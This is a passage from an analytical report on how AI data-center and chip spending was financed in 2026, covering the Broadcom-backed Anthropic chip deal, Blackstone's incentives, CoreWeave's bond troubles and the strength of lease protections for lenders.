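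The deal went ahead, and the lenders announced it on October 26 in a joint statement, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). The three banks are arranging the senior debt, and Blackstone is "the sole provider of the committed portion" of the subordinated debt. That wording implies that nobody had yet committed to provide the rest of the subordinated debt, about $9 billion by the reported figures. Broadcom expects to start delivering the chips in 2027, so the lenders had signed by late October but probably had not yet paid out most of the money.

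Reuters put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the total, in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Some of the banks considered leaving the deal because the pay no longer covered the risk, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！博通CEO"亲自下场"，华尔街紧盯明年Q1"巨债发行"*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and agreed to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the debt as bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027.

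Broadcom's protection covers only the senior debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to make up any gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding lease amount and what the equipment sells for. The percentage seems to come from the size of the senior debt, since 72.5 percent of $60 billion is exactly $43.5 billion.

Suppose the SPV spends all $63 billion on equipment, pays an average of 7 percent interest and repays its lenders in five equal yearly payments. After two payments it still owes $40.3 billion, of which $29.2 billion is senior and $11.1 billion subordinated. Suppose Anthropic then stops paying, the SPV sells all the equipment, and Blackstone's funds hold half of the subordinated debt. The table shows the result, in billions of dollars, for four rates at which the equipment might have lost value.

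| Yearly fall in value | Sale price | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Subordinated lenders lose | Blackstone funds' half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 42.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24% | 36.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 30.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 22.7 | 6.6 | 0 | 11.1 | 5.5 |

At a decline of 18 percent a year, roughly what 2026 rents suggest for H100s, everyone gets their money back. At 30 percent, the subordinated lenders lose about 85 percent of what they are still owed, but Broadcom pays nothing, because its guarantee starts to cost it money only after those lenders have lost everything. TPUs may also be harder to sell than H100s, because far fewer companies have software written for them.

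However, Broadcom indirectly helps the subordinated lenders. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, reports that Broadcom will lend Anthropic money towards the leases. The loan makes a missed payment less likely in the next few years, but it adds to Anthropic's debt and Broadcom's exposure. This was Broadcom's second such deal in five months. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time, according to KSL.

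### Blackstone's shares in Anthropic

Blackstone also owns part of its borrower, Anthropic. It invested $200 million in early 2026, when the company was valued at $350 billion, according to 金融界. In May, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. At that price, Blackstone's investment would have been worth about $500 million, allowing for the new shares Anthropic had issued since.

This is small compared with a $9 billion loan. If Anthropic fails, the shares will probably be worth nothing, while the loan's value will depend on the price of used TPUs. Blackstone is also Anthropic's partner in the company that supplies engineers to businesses adopting Claude. These ties give Blackstone more information about Anthropic and more reasons to hope that it is healthy.

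### Who earns the fees and who takes the losses

Blackstone makes most of its money from fees for managing clients' money. It usually takes a management fee, which is a percentage of the money in a fund, and a performance fee, which is a share of the profit above some minimum. It can also earn fees for arranging loans. Its main credit fund for individuals charges 1.25 percent of net assets a year, plus 12.5 percent of the fund's income if investors have earned at least 5 percent.

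Suppose the $9 billion of Anthropic debt were in funds with those terms. At 10 percent, interest would be $900 million a year. Blackstone would take about $113 million as its management fee and $98 million as its performance fee, leaving clients about $690 million, a 7.7 percent return. If the debt then became worthless, clients would lose up to $9 billion. Blackstone would lose about $211 million a year in fees, plus whatever it and its staff had invested alongside the clients, usually a few percent of a fund. The real fees are probably lower, because large institutions pay less than this.

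The clients include pension funds, wealthy individuals and insurance companies. Apollo owns a large insurer, Athene, so it loses money directly if Athene's investments go bad. Blackstone mostly manages money for insurers that other people own, and those insurers bear the losses.

A large loss would still hurt Blackstone. Clients who had lost money would be slow to give it more, some could withdraw from its credit funds, and its share price depends on investors' belief that it will keep growing. In some older types of fund, it might also have to return performance fees it had already collected. But Blackstone's losses would come later and be much smaller than its clients' losses. The arrangement gives Blackstone a good reason to keep raising and investing money for AI, even when someone investing only their own savings might stop.

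### What does the 7 percent figure count?

About 7 percent of the $1.4 trillion that Blackstone manages is reportedly in AI infrastructure, which would be about $98 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the size of its data center business. Schwarzman put it at more than $150 billion in April, and Stenlund (2026), in *Blackstone går all in på AI*, a Swedish business report, put the portfolio at $200 billion in October.

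Debt probably explains most of the gap. Assets under management generally include the clients' stake in a building and money they have promised but not yet paid in, while the value of a data center portfolio also includes the part of the building that lenders paid for. A $100 million data center with a $50 million mortgage adds $100 million to the portfolio but only $50 million to assets under management. If lenders paid for about half of the $200 billion, the clients' stake would be about $100 billion, which is close to 7 percent. This is an inference from the two totals, and Blackstone may define the figure differently.

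If the 7 percent figure is right, it is a fair measure of how much of the clients' money is in data centers, but it leaves out the money that Blackstone's companies owe to others, which matters more to anyone worried about AI debt. The figure may also leave out the chip loans to CoreWeave and Anthropic. It almost certainly leaves out companies that aren't infrastructure but would suffer in an AI slump, such as software businesses that sell to AI developers.

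Any one client's exposure may also differ greatly from the firm-wide average. A client invested only in a Blackstone life sciences fund may have almost nothing in data centers, while the funds that own QTS have far more than 7 percent. Blackstone itself could probably survive the loss of the entire $98 billion, most of which would fall on its clients, but some of its funds could not.

### Does Blackstone's interest discredit Khaira's claim?

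Blackstone would benefit if people believed Khaira. QTS, AirTrunk and the Google venture need cheap loans, and the loans that Blackstone's funds already hold are worth more when investors are calm. He also spoke at an awkward time, when Blackstone was within two weeks of announcing the largest AI loan yet and the banks in that deal were worried about whether they could sell their share.

But Blackstone also earns more on new loans when other lenders are afraid. *Blackstone flags new opportunity in highly leveraged AI boom* (Reuters, in VCCircle, 2026) reports that on October 22 Gray described the wider spreads on some AI debt as a potential opportunity. The rise from 8.5 to 10 percent on Anthropic's junior debt is worth $135 million a year on $9 billion. Blackstone probably does best when lenders are nervous enough to demand high rates but not so frightened that its existing borrowers can't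 refinance. Khaira's claim implies a similar market, in which some lenders may lose money but the financial system is safe.

None of this makes him wrong. Blackstone has presumably read the full lease between Anthropic and the SPV, so it should know whether Anthropic can cancel, what happens if the chips arrive late and who is paid first in a bankruptcy. Outsiders know about the 72.5 percent formula only because Broadcom had to disclose it to regulators. If Khaira says the contracts behind these loans are strong, his view deserves more weight than a guess by someone who hasn't seen them.

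Blackstone's willingness to lend is some evidence too, since it chose the layer of the October deal that Broadcom doesn't guarantee. But a 10 percent yield could compensate for a substantial risk of default. If government bonds yield 5 percent and a default would wipe out the subordinated debt, a lender at 10 percent would do as well on average as a holder of government bonds even with about a 4.5 percent chance of default each year, or roughly one in five over five years. Blackstone presumably thinks the real chance is lower, or that it would recover something. Still, a firm could make this loan while believing that Anthropic had a serious chance of failing, particularly as most of the money belongs to its clients.

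Good access to the contracts is also less useful for the question Khaira was answering, which was whether losses on AI debt could turn into a crisis. Before 2008, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch could examine the mortgages they packaged into bonds, yet they kept so many of the supposedly safest bonds that they lost tens of billions of dollars. A lender can know its own loans well without knowing how many other firms have made the same bet, or how much those firms have borrowed to make it. Khaira would also need to know those things, and he can't learn them from Anthropic's lease.

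## How much has been borrowed, and why did lenders grow wary in autumn 2026?

Companies borrowed between $570 billion and $680 billion for AI in the first eleven months of 2026. In the autumn, some of them had to pay far more for new debt, and at least one strong borrower raised much less than it wanted.

### What the totals count

Estimates vary because people disagree about which debts to include. Amazon might sell a bond to pay for chips, warehouses or both, and a private loan to a developer may never appear in a public record. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) includes several of the main estimates. The highest, from the US Federal Reserve, is more than $680 billion of debt related to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It covers public bonds and bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell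 to large institutions without a full public offering. It excludes private placements, which companies sell directly to a few investors, and probably most private credit loans, so it may leave out much of the lending that firms like Blackstone do.

A narrower count by the investment bank Morgan Stanley reached $466 billion by the end of September, more than twice the $216 billion for all of 2025, according to *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*, 高's article for a Chinese financial news site. Six large companies sold $254 billion of that debt: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

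| Amount | Who counted | What it covers | Already borrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $254 billion | Morgan Stanley | Bonds of six large companies, January to September 2026 | Yes |
| $466 billion | Morgan Stanley | AI-related debt worldwide, January to September 2026, including the $254 billion | Yes |
| Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve | Public and Rule 144A debt for advanced computing, by October 2026 | Yes |
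| Over $1 trillion | Federal Reserve | Leases that have not begun | No |
| Over $2 trillion | Federal Reserve | Guarantees and contract commitments | No |
| Just over $4 trillion | Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debt and commitments together | Partly |

Loans secured on data centers and chips are harder to total. Morgan Stanley estimates that about 30 percent of all AI-related debt is secured. If that share holds for the $466 billion, borrowers pledged buildings, leases or chips as collateral for about $140 billion of it. Subtracting the securitizations still to come from the bank's forecast for the year suggests that they had raised only about $20 billion.

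For chips alone, the best available figure is about $133 billion, the sum of known deals. Neoclouds had borrowed about $35 billion, and the two Anthropic deals add $35 billion and $63 billion. But lenders pay out the Anthropic money in stages, so the amount owed is much smaller. Some of these loans may also be included in the broader totals.

### Debt already owed and spending only promised

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October, by Bloomberg's count. The sum covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It probably overlaps heavily with the Federal Reserve's figures for leases and commitments, which also come to more than $3 trillion.

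These sums are commitments to pay, not loans. A company that signs a 20-year lease may pay all the rent from its ordinary income. The totals also count future payments at face value, although at an interest rate of 5 percent, a company could cover a $1 billion payment due in 20 years by setting aside $377 million today. The four strongest hyperscalers can take on many such commitments because, by Morgan Stanley's figures, their debts are only about 1.3 times their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

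But other companies borrow against these promises. Meta has agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing through 2031 (Faisal, 2026, *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*), and CoreWeave uses that agreement to get loans for chips. Meta's promise then appears in the trillions of commitments and CoreWeave's loan in the hundreds of billions of debt, although both pay for the same machines. The Hyperion campus can appear three times, in the SPV's bonds, Meta's future rent and Meta's guarantee. Adding the $4 trillion to the $680 billion therefore counts many data centers more than once.

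### The fall in new debt from June to September

In August, lenders were already asking for high rates but still had plenty of money. That month, Blackstone's data center company QTS sold $3.9 billion of five-year investment-grade bonds for a site in Georgia linked to Microsoft. Investors ordered about $23 billion, six times the amount on sale, compared with an average of 3.8 times for investment-grade bonds that year. QTS still had to pay 7.228 percent, closer to the rates on junk bonds, according to 鲍 in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*.

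New AI debt then fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley. The bank counted none in the American investment-grade market in September. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) gives the same monthly figures, but they seem to come from the same count, so they don't confirm it independently.

Sales did fall on that count, but measuring from June makes the drop look larger. Sales averaged about $52 billion a month over the first nine months, and June's total was more than double that, while September's was less than half. September was the second-lowest month of the year. Because sales had dropped every month since June, the lowest month must have come in the first half, before the boom peaked.

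A count of new debt also doesn't show whether lenders are refusing or borrowers aren't asking. Morgan Stanley thought the slowdown came mainly from borrowers, because hyperscalers had raised most of the year's money early and were pacing themselves. It also blamed slow permits, scarce electricity and local opposition, which delay projects before they need loans. Another cause it cited was a sharp rise in interest rates, which forced some borrowers to renegotiate. It called September a pause and expected a recovery in the fourth quarter. Morgan Stanley isn't neutral, because it earns fees from arranging this debt, including the August sale for QTS and the October deal for Anthropic.

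Events in October mostly supported the bank. The Anthropic deal alone was nearly three times the size of September's total, though the lenders will pay it out over several years. Ehsan (2026) reported on October 27, in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, that corporate bond sales had passed a record set during the pandemic. A record annual total could hide a weak month or two, but it would be surprising if the market had stopped working.

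Higher interest rates made borrowing harder. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had risen above 5 percent, and investment-grade bonds had lost 4 percent in the third quarter. Morgan Stanley warned that losses of that size could lead people to withdraw money from bond funds, leaving the funds with less to lend.

### Oracle and SoftBank

Oracle had a harder time than the other large companies. S&P downgraded it to BBB- in July, and by September banks were struggling to sell an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that Oracle plans to use. Dealers were quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 吳. Construction delays, doubts about the site's power supply and the growth of Oracle's debts put buyers off.

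Banks that arrange such a loan usually promise the money first and then sell most of the loan to other investors. If they had sold all $18 billion at 90 cents on the dollar, they would have lost $1.8 billion, less any fees. They can instead keep the loan and wait for repayment, but that leaves them less room to lend again, which is one way trouble at a single project can make money scarcer for others.

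Oracle added to the doubts in late September by sending the developer, Blue Owl, a notice of force majeure, a contract term that can excuse a company from its obligations because of events outside its control. Oracle worried that the site would not be ready on time in 2028, according to *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider will claw its...* (Edwards, 2026). That was alarming for a lender counting on Oracle's rent, even if Oracle never used the notice to leave.

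SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor with a large stake in OpenAI, did raise the money it wanted. It sold about $10 billion of junk-rated bonds in September, more than 40 percent of that month's AI debt. Without that sale, the month's total would have been about $13 billion. SoftBank is a risky borrower for a different reason than Oracle. OpenAI pays no dividends, so SoftBank has to pay its interest from other investments, by selling assets, or by borrowing more. Investors were still willing to lend to such a company at junk-bond rates.

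### CoreWeave's trouble in October

CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June and $46.9 billion three months later. Only about $17.6 billion of that was in the seven chip loans, based on figures that *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took from the company's filings. The parent company owed most of the rest, including unsecured bonds and money due to suppliers.

The parent, CoreWeave, needs so much because chip loans rarely cover the full cost of the chips. Under one recent loan, lenders pay for at most 70 percent of the equipment, so CoreWeave has to find at least $3 billion elsewhere for every $10 billion of equipment. It also has to cover its overheads and the interest on its own bonds. In the first nine months of 2026, it raised $14.5 billion by selling ordinary bonds and convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares. Buyers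 of those bonds were relying on CoreWeave itself to repay them and had no first claim on the payments from Meta or Microsoft.

In October those investors lost confidence. CoreWeave had sold bonds at a yield of 9.675 percent in June, and by the middle of October they yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). If the bonds had about five years left, their price had fallen by about 18 percent. Borrowing the missing $3 billion would now cost CoreWeave about $450 million a year in interest, compared with $290 million at the June yield.

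On October 14, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of the rising yield on X and asked whether AI was creating a bubble in private credit. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15 percent that day. In an interview published at about the same time, CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee told the *Financial Times* that he wanted to borrow more from insurers, whose money he described as "unlimited".

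The next day the yield on another CoreWeave bond passed 16 percent. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that insuring the company's debt against default cost about 10 percent of the insured amount a year. Reuters took this to imply a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier.

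The rough formula for expected loss gives a similar answer. If lenders would recover 40 percent after a default, then

p = 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17

so the chance of default is about 17 percent a year, or about 60 percent over five years. But this isn't quite a forecast. People who sell this insurance want extra pay for taking a frightening risk, so they charge more than the loss they expect. Most of them presumably thought CoreWeave more likely to survive than the calculation implies, though they clearly thought default was a serious possibility.

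Evan Schlossman, of the investment company Neostellar Capital, defended CoreWeave, telling Edwards that its customers had signed "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they must pay even if they don't use the computing. These contracts were worth $103.7 billion in June, and CoreWeave expected to receive 41 percent of that, about $43 billion, by the end of 2028. By Schlossman's account, Microsoft and the other customers will provide the money for the debts. Neostellar stood to gain if CoreWeave did well, because it had bought $25 million of the company's shares in 2024 and still held most of them.

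The contracts are a good reason to think CoreWeave has a real business, but the company has to spend heavily to earn the $43 billion in revenue. It planned to spend at least $35 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 alone. Some of these assets will earn money well after 2028, but lenders and suppliers want to be paid before then.

Jonathan Gray of Blackstone was more careful in October, when he called CoreWeave's fundamentals sound but accepted that financing was hard. Both can be true, because a company whose contracts are worth more than its debts can still fail if the payments arrive too late and nobody will lend to it in the meantime.

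### CoreWeave's change of plan

On November 10, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that the company did not intend to sell any more unsecured debt at the parent-company level through 2027 "at current yields". Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports that the company raised its revenue and spending forecasts the same day. It now planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, against revenue of about $13 billion.

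Both sides could cite the results. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168 percent from a year earlier, and its contracted future revenue had reached $132.5 billion. But interest cost $846 million, four times its operating income of $207 million. Operating income understates the cash CoreWeave had for interest, because it subtracts depreciation on chips the company has already paid for. Even so, CoreWeave had nowhere near enough cash to pay for its expansion as well.

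CoreWeave expected customers to supply part of the difference through about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. This money is cheap, but customers will pay in advance only if they believe CoreWeave will be around to deliver. Collecting it early also leaves less to collect later, when CoreWeave still has to run the data centers and repay its lenders. Nearly $11 billion of its debt falls due in 2027.

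### The QTS debt sale in November

CoreWeave was losing money and had a junk rating, so lenders naturally worried about it first. QTS has an investment-grade rating and a good reputation in the industry, but when it tried to raise $800 million from private investors in November, it got only about $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026).

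Only $100 million of the money QTS raised was a seven-year note for private investors, and the other $200 million was a bank loan whose interest rate was still undecided, according to 金融界's *黑石旗下QTS私募融资缩水60% 仅完成约3亿美元* (2026). Private investors provided one-eighth of what QTS had asked them for. QTS had wanted the money to replace an existing bank loan, so the shortfall didn't stop any construction.

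Some investors thought the rate was too low. Others had already lent QTS as much as their rules allowed, because it had raised billions in the private market over the previous 18 months. Blackstone could probably have attracted more of the first group by offering a higher rate. 金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026) explains that Blackstone refused because investors would then have demanded higher rates on debt from its other companies.

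The refusal makes financial sense because letting one small sale fail was much cheaper for Blackstone than risking higher rates on all its data center debt. An extra percentage point on the missing $500 million would have cost only $5 million a year. If lenders have paid for about half of Blackstone's $200 billion data center portfolio, as the earlier estimate suggested, an extra point on all that debt would eventually cost about $1 billion a year.

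The investors who had reached their limits are more worrying, because a higher rate can tempt a reluctant lender but not a fund that is not allowed to lend more to QTS. A month earlier, credit strategists had similarly complained in Baird-Remba's *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (2026) that years of large and poorly announced AI bond sales were straining investors' portfolios.

### CoreWeave's deals in December

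In early December, CoreWeave sold its planned $4.35 billion loan, backed by Meta's payments and the chips for Meta's contract. Investors ordered more than $10 billion, which let CoreWeave cut the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 3 points above the benchmark, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The company had said that a loan of this kind would cover more than 90 percent of the equipment's cost. That leaves the parent with much less to fund than a 70 percent loan does.

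Three days later, on December 7, CoreWeave announced that it had lined up more than $9.5 billion, including that loan. The trading firm Jane Street, which is also a CoreWeave customer, agreed to buy $3 billion of shares and warrants at $60 each. The rest of the money was a customer prepayment of more than $1.5 billion and about $650 million from selling shares on the stock market. *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company now considered its existing contracts fully funded until the end of 2027.

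More than half of the $9.5 billion was therefore not borrowed. That gives CoreWeave's lenders more protection against losses, at existing shareholders' expense. Jane Street's warrants give it the right to buy more shares later at $95. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values that right at $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion. A company with easy access to the bond market probably wouldn't have given away so much to raise $3 billion.

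CoreWeave has solved its immediate problem, as long as its costs don't rise and its customers pay on time. But it would have to raise more money to take on new contracts. Its unsecured bonds still yielded nearly 18 percent in late November, and it can't rely on a customer buying $3 billion of its shares every year.

### Were lenders being careful, or was a credit squeeze beginning?

A careful lender charges risky borrowers more and keeps lending to safe ones. In a credit squeeze, even safe borrowers struggle to get loans, because lenders are short of money or too frightened to tell good loans from bad. Several borrowers raised similar debt before and after the autumn, which shows how much the cost of borrowing changed.

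| Debt | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's chip loans, repaid by Meta | 2.25 points above benchmark (March) | 3 points above benchmark (December) |
| Anthropic's junior chip debt | 8.5% (June) | 10% (October) |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 9.675% (June) | About 15% (October) |

Lenders seem to have made these changes mostly out of caution. They asked for only three-quarters of a point more on CoreWeave debt backed by Meta's payments, about $33 million a year on the December loan, but more than five points more on debt that relied on CoreWeave itself. The general rise in interest rates explains part of the increase on the Anthropic debt and the CoreWeave bonds, but it can't explain so large a gap between two kinds of debt from the same company.

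Greater care by lenders explains only part of this. If they were only sorting strong borrowers from weak ones, QTS should have sold most of its $800 million of debt, perhaps at a slightly higher rate. It sold little, partly because investors already held so much of its debt. The banks behind the Anthropic deal also hesitated, although Broadcom had promised to cover most of their possible losses. These look like early signs of a shortage of lenders with room for more AI debt, which is a different problem from a shortage of good projects.

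The shortage could easily get worse because the borrowers' plans keep growing. Morgan Stanley expects six hyperscalers to spend about $1.4 trillion on equipment and buildings in 2027, at least $300 billion more than most analysts forecast. The hyperscalers can pay for much of this from their own income and outbid other borrowers for the rest. Neoclouds and developers would then have to offer higher rates, sell more shares or build less.

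So far, some lenders have lost money on paper, chiefly CoreWeave's bondholders and the banks left with Oracle's loan. AI investment hasn't slumped. CoreWeave raised its spending plans a month after its bonds collapsed. There is also no sign of a crisis in the wider financial system, because companies outside AI could still sell bonds. That fits Khaira's claim, though a few bad weeks for one neocloud are only a mild test of it.

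The banks behind the Anthropic deal plan a harder sale early in 2027, of about $21 billion in bonds. That is more than 25 times what QTS was seeking, and some of the same investors may have to buy the bonds.

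## Do long leases and strong tenants protect the lenders?

Investors who buy the Anthropic bonds in 2027 will rely on Anthropic's lease and on Broadcom's promise to cover some losses. Most lenders to AI projects rely on a lease or a similar contract, and cite it as the main reason their debt is safe. Before construction starts, a tenant agrees to rent the data center for many years and to pay whether or not it uses the space. Lenders also argue that computing power is so scarce that the owner could easily find another tenant.

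### Jonathan Gray's case that AI is the opposite of a bubble

Gray, Blackstone's president, made the argument in an interview published on September 4 and summarized in The Brussels Times' *AI investments are anything but a bubble, says Blackstone boss* (2026). In a classic bubble, he said, developers build first and hope for customers, as they did with property and with telecom networks in the 1990s. He said AI customers already exist, and nobody builds a one-gigawatt data center on speculation.

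The sums make this plausible. At a client event in May, Gray said Blackstone expected to sign leases for six gigawatts that year (Blackstone, 2026). He put the cost at about $100 billion for the data centers and another $200 billion for the chips, so a one-gigawatt site would cost about $17 billion before the chips. Few lenders would put up most of that without knowing who would pay the rent.

Gray also thinks supply will stay short. In July, New York State stopped issuing permits for new large data centers for a year. The governor of Texas paused two projects while officials reviewed their use of water and energy, and there aren't enough turbines for the power plants that data centers need. In Hong Kong in November, Gray said Blackstone's own companies had increased their spending on AI models twentyfold in a year, according to 金融界. The increase is less impressive if they had been spending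 very little, but they presumably wouldn't have kept spending more without some benefit.

Executives at Blackstone and two other large investment firms described their leases to Reuters or investors in October. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) gives the terms.

| Firm | Usual length of lease | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | 15 to 20 years at first, for most of its data centers | 96% of tenants have investment-grade ratings, and their average market value is $2.5 trillion |
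| Blue Owl | 15 to 20 years | Rent rises every year |
| Ares | 12 to 15 years | Rent rises with inflation, and tenants have no right to terminate |

A lease like this can protect a lender very well. Suppose Microsoft rents a finished building for 15 years, and the rent is enough to repay a 15-year loan in full. A glut of data centers in 2030 would lower the rent on new leases, but Microsoft would still owe the old rent. The lender would lose money only if Microsoft couldn't pay or refused to. Many lenders to telecom companies in the 1990s had no comparable protection.

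Not everyone agrees that developers have stopped speculating. Alex Davis runs Disruptive, an investment firm with billions of dollars in AI and other technology companies. In a letter to investors at the end of 2025, reported by Fortune, he predicted a "significant financing crisis" among "speculative landlords" as soon as 2027 or 2028. Davis expects hyperscalers to own their data centers eventually, which would leave the landlords short of tenants. So far the hyperscalers have kept renting, as Meta's El Paso deal and Blackstone's six gigawatts show. But Gray spoke only of gigawatt sites, so a developer could still be putting up a much smaller building without a tenant.

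A signed lease also doesn't remove the speculation, because the tenant now has to guess how much computing it will need in ten years. If the tenant guesses wrong, the lender's safety depends on whether the tenant can still pay the rent. Gray accepts that some companies in the AI race will fail.

### Can the tenants afford the rent?

Meta's operations brought in about $116 billion of cash in 2025. The rent on Hyperion will average about $3.1 billion a year for the first four years, less than 3 percent of that cash, so Meta could pay it even if the whole campus were empty.

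Hyperscalers have less spare cash than they used to. Morgan Stanley expects six of them to spend $1.4 trillion in 2027, an average of about $233 billion each, which is twice the cash Meta's operations brought in during 2025. But a hyperscaler that runs short can cancel data centers it hasn't started and keep paying for the ones it has. AI investment would slump, but the lenders to existing buildings might lose nothing. Arun points out in PREA Quarterly that Google and Microsoft can add AI to software that businesses already pay for, so they don't need AI to succeed as a separate product.

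OpenAI has no older business to fall back on. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026), and reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Its losses are just as large. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), while the *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5 billion (cited in Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). The figures probably differ because the lower one leaves out costs such as shares given to staff.

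A landlord cares more about a tenant's cash than about its accounting losses. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that the company has committed to $750 billion of computing through 2030 and recently cut its fundraising target to $20 billion. If most of the $750 billion is spread evenly over the four years from 2027, OpenAI will owe nearly $190 billion a year. In October its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Even very fast growth might not raise revenue enough to cover those bills in time, so anyone who depends on OpenAI's rent also depends on investors continuing to fund it.

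Anthropic is in much better shape. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports from its stock market prospectus that first-half revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that is a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic's operations produced $3.9 billion of cash, and it had about $3.45 billion left after buying equipment, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. In the second quarter, its sales of $11.6 billion comfortably covered the $5.6 billion it spent on computing.

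But the bills will grow quickly. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in November it raised $81.3 billion more by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That makes about $200 billion, enough to pay nearly half of the non-cancellable sum without selling more shares. Few young companies have had as much money to pay their landlords, and it should last for several years.

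Some of the leases last much longer than that. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has a 20-year lease from TeraWulf, a data center developer, on a campus in Kentucky. Customers can switch AI models far more quickly. Arun describes them leaving Claude and OpenAI's models for Google's Gemini 3, then moving in large numbers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to disappointment with some of its models and to stronger competition from OpenAI. Growing 45 percent in three months is still extraordinary, but lenders can't infer much from it about how Anthropic will be doing in 2040.

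Some of these contracts are also much weaker than their totals suggest. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under an agreement that runs to May 2029. The payments from December 2026 onward add up to more than $37 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion. A lender who accepted the agreement as security for a five-year loan would be relying on Anthropic to keep wanting the computing.

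Blackstone's 96 percent figure suggests that most of its tenants are more like Meta than OpenAI. But Oracle is also investment grade, at one step above junk, and the average market value doesn't rule out a tenant like Oracle. Four tenants worth $3 trillion each and one worth $500 billion would average $2.5 trillion. These figures also describe Blackstone's data centers, while its $9 billion of subordinated debt in the October chip deal depends on Anthropic, which had a junk rating in June.

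### Few customers, with ties to their suppliers

Even a hyperscaler's demand for data centers may depend on one or two AI companies. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle.

If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would still owe rent to its landlords and could pay it from its other businesses. Oracle would find this much harder, because it has more debt for its size and a weaker credit rating. Both would have space they no longer needed, so they would sign fewer new leases and let old ones expire. The landlords hurt by this would include any who needed a hyperscaler to renew in order to repay a loan, even if they had never dealt with OpenAI.

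Neoclouds depend even more on a few customers. Arun reports that Microsoft and Nvidia supplied more than 70 percent of CoreWeave's yearly revenue, though CoreWeave has since signed contracts with Meta, another large customer.

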